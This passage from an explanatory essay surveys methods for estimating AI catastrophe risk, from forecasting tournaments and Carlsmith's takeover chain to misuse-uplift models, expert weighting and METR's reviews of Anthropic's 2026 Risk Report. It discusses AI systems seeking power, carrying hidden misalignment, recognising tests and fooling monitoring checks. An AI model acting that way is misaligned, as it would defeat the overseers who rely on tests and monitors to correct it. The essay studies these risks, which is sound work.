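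Todd, who expected faster progress than most, includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames part of the error on hesitating between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and on reading percentages too literally. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

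Forecasts about the wider economy fared differently. AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment so far. People who are good at predicting what AI systems can do therefore may not be good at predicting how those systems will affect society, which is what forecasting a catastrophe requires.

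### Why progress does not settle the risk

People who expected fast progress also tend to worry more about catastrophe, so it is tempting to treat their success on the first question as support for their views on the second. To see how far that goes, separate the two:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction | powerful AI),

where powerful AI means a system capable of causing extinction, and both events have the deadline of 2100. Underestimating progress affects mainly the first factor. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% came from a 50% chance of powerful AI and a 0.76% chance of extinction if it arrived. If they became certain that it would arrive, their estimate would double to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the experts' 3%. For the first factor alone to close the gap, they would have to have started with a chance of powerful AI below about 13%.

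Faster progress could also change the second factor. It leaves less time to build safeguards, which would raise the risk. But each more capable system that does no great harm is some reassurance, although a weak one if later systems will have abilities that current ones lack. Forecasters who agree about the pace of progress can still disagree about which effect is larger.

The correlations between tournament forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so nobody can cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters share their view of these risks. Forecasting skill could still matter, because only a few of the questions concerned AI, and many of the others were about energy, where knowledge of AI doesn't help.

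A longer forecasting record would be of limited help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Using a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened, they calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in their scores. If both answer the same questions, about 110,000 are enough, or about 1,100 if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. Persistent overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle, but no forecaster has close to 1,100 resolved questions about existential risks, and a good record on other rare events might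 not carry over to AI.

A later exercise brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, but many of their disagreements came from broader differences in worldview. The original tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on AI progress, but neither group will have to change its view of what happens next.

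## AI risk models built step by step from partial data

Single figures like the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% don't show why the two groups disagree. If both groups split the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one separately, they can at least find where they disagree. An analyst can also use a different analogue for each step, such as attack records for one and tests of AI systems for another. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated risk step by step like this, and its engineers could look up failure rates for many of the parts. Modellers of AI risk have data for some steps and only opinion for the rest.

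### Carlsmith's six steps to a takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known early estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He listed six things that would all have to be true by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
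| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives 5.1%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. Reviewers who estimated the same steps got results from well under 0.001% to more than 77%. Comparing estimates for each step showed where people disagreed but did not bring them closer together.

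Critics of such chains point out that people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. If each of six steps has a true probability of 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously gives each step 60% gets 4.7%. Dividing almost any event into enough steps can make it look unlikely. The estimate will also be too low if the chain omits other routes to the same outcome, and too high if it omits a necessary step.

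The rapid progress since 2022 is evidence mainly about the first step. Setting the first two steps to 100% raises the product only to 9.9%. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence about the fourth step, although they did far less than $1 trillion of damage. No record exists for the fifth step, from serious harm to a permanent loss of control, and Carlsmith's 40% is a judgement.

### Attack records and uplift

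Misuse is easier to model than takeover, because people were breaking into computers and seeking biological weapons long before AI could help them. Those attacks provide a baseline. *Uplift* is the factor by which access to AI raises an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about human-caused epidemics, for example, the median estimate of the annual risk showed a fivefold uplift, from 0.3% to 1.5%, if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

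Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the estimate more finely. The analyst builds scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps only the most plausible and representative ones. The next step is to estimate what four quantities would be without AI: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts then estimate how AI would change each one.

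In this example with invented numbers, criminals lock hospitals' files and demand payment. Each range runs from a low estimate to a high one.

| Quantity | Without AI | Uplift | With AI | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100–200 | 1–1.5 | 100–300 | 100–300 groups |
| Attempts per group per year | 5–10 | 2–6 | 10–60 | 1,000–18,000 attempts |
| Chance of success | 2–4% | 1.5–3 | 3–12% | 30–2,160 successes |
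| Damage per success | $2–4 million | 1–2 | $2–8 million | $60 million–$17.3 billion |

The high estimate of yearly damage is 16 times the low one without AI ($320 million against $20 million) and 288 times the low one with AI. The gap is this wide because the ranges of the individual estimates multiply, although none is especially vague and the widest range in the fourth column spans a factor of six.

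Combining all the low values, or all the high ones, makes sense only if the errors all go the same way. Murray and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for all the quantities. If each baseline and uplift range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, and the errors are independent, then the 90% range for the damage is about $360 million to $2.9 billion, a factor of only eight.

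Independence is hard to defend here, because an AI model that helps with one part of an attack probably helps with others. In their report on a 2026 expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models are built on this assumption anyway, partly because even ten quantities form 45 pairs that might be related. The assumption matters most for extreme outcomes. In the example, the chance that damage exceeds $5 billion a year is 0.6% if the errors are independent and 18% if they move together perfectly.

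Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that an expert who expects a large uplift everywhere has that view reflected throughout the draw. They do not model the likely increase in attackers that better odds of success would bring. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they probably underestimate the total risk when losses have a heavy tail.

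A model can also break an attack's chance of success into steps. Suppose an attacker has to get into the network (80%), avoid detection (50%) and disable the backups (10%), which gives a 4% chance overall. Doubling the last probability would double the total, but AI can't double the first because it is already above 50%. Murray and colleagues skip uplift estimates for steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since AI could multiply those probabilities by at most 1.18. Knowing which step holds attackers back also helps defenders decide where to spend money.

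To connect uplift to AI tests, the team asks experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably do one benchmark task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts estimate how likely a given group of criminals would be to succeed with its help. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating test scores to risk. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The curve also relies on applying test results to a new setting, and nobody has observed how much a model with a given score helps a real criminal.

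*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI models of the time raised the estimated risk for seven of them. AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks raised it significantly further. This second result is probably more relevant now, after a year of rapid progress. No single quantity explained most of the increase across the nine kinds of attack.

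These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. Nine human experts estimated uplift for one scenario, while language models playing the parts of experts produced estimates at scale. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the language models often predicted much less uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts disagreed with one another most about those quantities, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

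### Networks, thresholds and bands

Governments and developers often need to know whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which they should act, such as by pausing a release. A California law, for example, defines catastrophic risk partly by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate the chance of crossing such a threshold, with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access) as its case study.

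A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one fact changes the probability of another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI model gives attackers real help. With that help, each of two steps in an attack succeeds 60% of the time, and without it 10%, so each step has a 35% chance of success overall. The network gives an 18.5% chance that both succeed. This is higher than the 12% from multiplying 35% by itself, because both steps depend on whether the attackers have real help. If investigators find that the first step has succeeded, the chance that the AI model gives real help rises from 50% to 86%, and the chance that the second step succeeds rises from 35% to 53%.

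Murray and colleagues also use a network, but mainly to add up the steps of particular attacks, whereas Jackson and colleagues use one to represent the wider system, including defences. Large networks are hard to fill in, because a fact with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at representing a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

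Both approaches start from threats that somebody has already thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to search more systematically. Assessors work through lists of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from incompetence as well as from skill, and trace paths forward from the system's features and backward from possible harms. For the likelihood they use

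P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

These models give a broad band rather than an exact probability. A band suits the quality of the evidence, but if three factors are each known only to within a tenfold range, their product could fall anywhere in a thousandfold range, which is often too wide to show whether a risk is above or below a threshold. Murray and colleagues add that the search for scenarios can produce an overwhelming number of them.

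| Method | From data | From expert judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with uplift (Murray and colleagues) | Past attacks and losses, benchmark scores | Choice of scenarios, uplift at each score | Range of yearly losses |
| Networks for thresholds (Jackson and colleagues) | Test results, incidents and intelligence on attackers, where they exist | The arrows, and many of the probabilities | Chance of crossing a threshold |
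| Adapted risk assessment (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Evidence of what the system can do | Paths to harm, bands for likelihood and severity | A report card of risk levels |

### Weighting experts by what they get right

All three methods rely on expert judgement where data are missing, so it matters how analysts collect those judgements. Murray and colleagues have experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. For each quantity, the experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking in this order reduces overconfidence. Murray and colleagues then give each expert's answers equal weight.

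The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Each expert states three values for every such question, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the lowest value once, in each of the two middle intervals nine times, and above the highest value once. The analyst measures the mismatch as

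2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each interval and pᵢ is the expected share. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts this into the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck.

Suppose the true values fall in one expert's four intervals 2, 8, 9 and 1 times, and in another's 6, 4, 4 and 6 times. The first expert scores 0.83 and the second about one in a million. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so the second expert would get almost no weight, however narrow their ranges.

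Testing experts on questions with known answers works best when those questions closely resemble the unanswered ones. An analyst modelling ransomware could ask experts about last year's attacks, which they may not have looked up. AI takeover has no close equivalents, and someone who estimates ransomware losses well might have no insight into whether people could regain control of an AI system. The 2022 forecasting tournament had the same limitation.

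### Checking models of events that have not happened

The 22 experts at the 2026 workshop listed many unsolved problems, such as how much detail to include, how to combine different kinds of evidence and who should be responsible for the models. They said that validating and updating the models were among the least technically developed parts of the field. Showing that a model of catastrophe is accurate requires comparing it with the outcomes it is supposed to help people avoid.

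Analysts can partly check models of common crimes against yearly losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses do not change, the model is probably wrong. This check is weaker for rare events. If AI raised the yearly chance of a deadly attack from 0.03% to 0.3%, ten years without one would still be 97% likely, compared with 99.7% before. Even for cybercrime, sources disagree widely about losses. As criminals adopt AI, analysts will also find it harder to measure attacks made without it, so they may no longer have a baseline for comparison.

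The workshop report suggests checking parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. In an uplift trial, researchers set two groups of novices the same task, give only one group access to AI, and compare the results with the risk model's estimate for that step. Analysts can also change each input to see how much the answer changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters little, but the answer could still be wrong.

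To check their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities, and the written reasons for them, before sending the figures to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for a field with plenty of attack data, but the check involved only one expert, and noticing an altered figure is easier than knowing the correct one.

Analysts could also use several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models disagree about total damage but all rank one defence above another, that may be enough to choose between the defences. Their agreement means less if they share experts and benchmarks, as it does for the closely related climate models used to study nuclear winter. Simulated experts add another problem, because analysts would be using AI to estimate the risks from AI. A model that covers only some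 kinds of attack gives a lower bound on the total risk, so it can help show that the risk is too high but not that it is acceptably low.

### Invented scenarios and insurance underwriters

A model cannot include an attack that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who infer future risks only from the first class have what the paper calls the *Lucretius problem*, named after the Roman poet who observed that a river seems the largest in the world to someone who has never seen a larger one.

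Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat to identify events that no one had imagined before. They use the usual insurance formula, which treats events as arriving at random and adds up the losses from each.

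Suppose recorded AI incidents happen ten times a year and cost $20 million each, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. Scenario writers then describe an attack that shuts down several countries' power grids, and underwriters give it a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a cost of $500 billion. This adds $1 billion a year, bringing the expected loss to $1.2 billion, six times the estimate based on past events. But if the right chance is 1 in 50,000, the scenario adds only $10 million. Most of the $1.2 billion therefore depends on a probability the underwriters have no data for.

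Their main precedent avoids this difficulty. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, the government asks insurers what they would lose in a precisely described attack. The 2024 exercise specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive for a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover. In the passage Carpenter and colleagues quote, the insurers have to estimate only the losses. The exercise is good evidence that insurers can estimate the severity of an event that has never happened, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate its frequency. For an AI takeover, even severity is a problem, because the insurers and the courts that enforce their contracts might no longer exist.

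Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to include many causes and possible countermeasures, and the writers to be independent of the underwriters. They argue that this would also restrain excessive pessimism, by forcing people to give low probabilities to implausible stories. Writing out the steps may well expose weak ones, but psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, even though adding detail can't make a story more probable. Separating the two teams stops writers from judging how likely their own scenarios are, but underwriters could still make this mistake.

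### Testing the argument against takeover

Models of misuse can draw on records of attacks, but takeover has no equivalent records. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline without AI does not apply to loss of control, so there is no existing risk for uplift to multiply. Cybersecurity analysts can build scenarios from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, while the workshop report finds no comparable framework for loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, because training may have just taught models to do well on the tests.

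Developers still have to decide whether to use and release their models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic splits the case that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe into eight main claims, many with probabilities stated in words. It judges it unlikely that its models have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they do have such misalignment, Anthropic considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

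Four arguments support the claim about hidden misalignment. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each argument on its own would lower someone's estimate from 50% to that figure. Four independent arguments would together lower it to about 1 in 440. If a model that could fool one check could fool them all, the chance would stay near 10%. Anthropic acknowledges a possible shared weakness, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

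Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

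The reviewers' agreement rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, and a simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires sufficient abilities (1%), hidden misalignment (5%) and a failure of safeguards (40%). Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.02%. If a later model certainly has the abilities, the risk rises a hundredfold to 2%, and the case for safety depends entirely on the evidence about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers trusted less.

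In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR based its agreement partly on the model's weeks in use without a major incident, a record far too short to rule out a rare catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers a different danger: AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much more access to Anthropic's internal data for this review. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an ability threshold can give warning well before the probability of catastrophe is high. To estimate that probability, METR or Anthropic would still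 have to estimate the later steps, and neither has a base rate for them.
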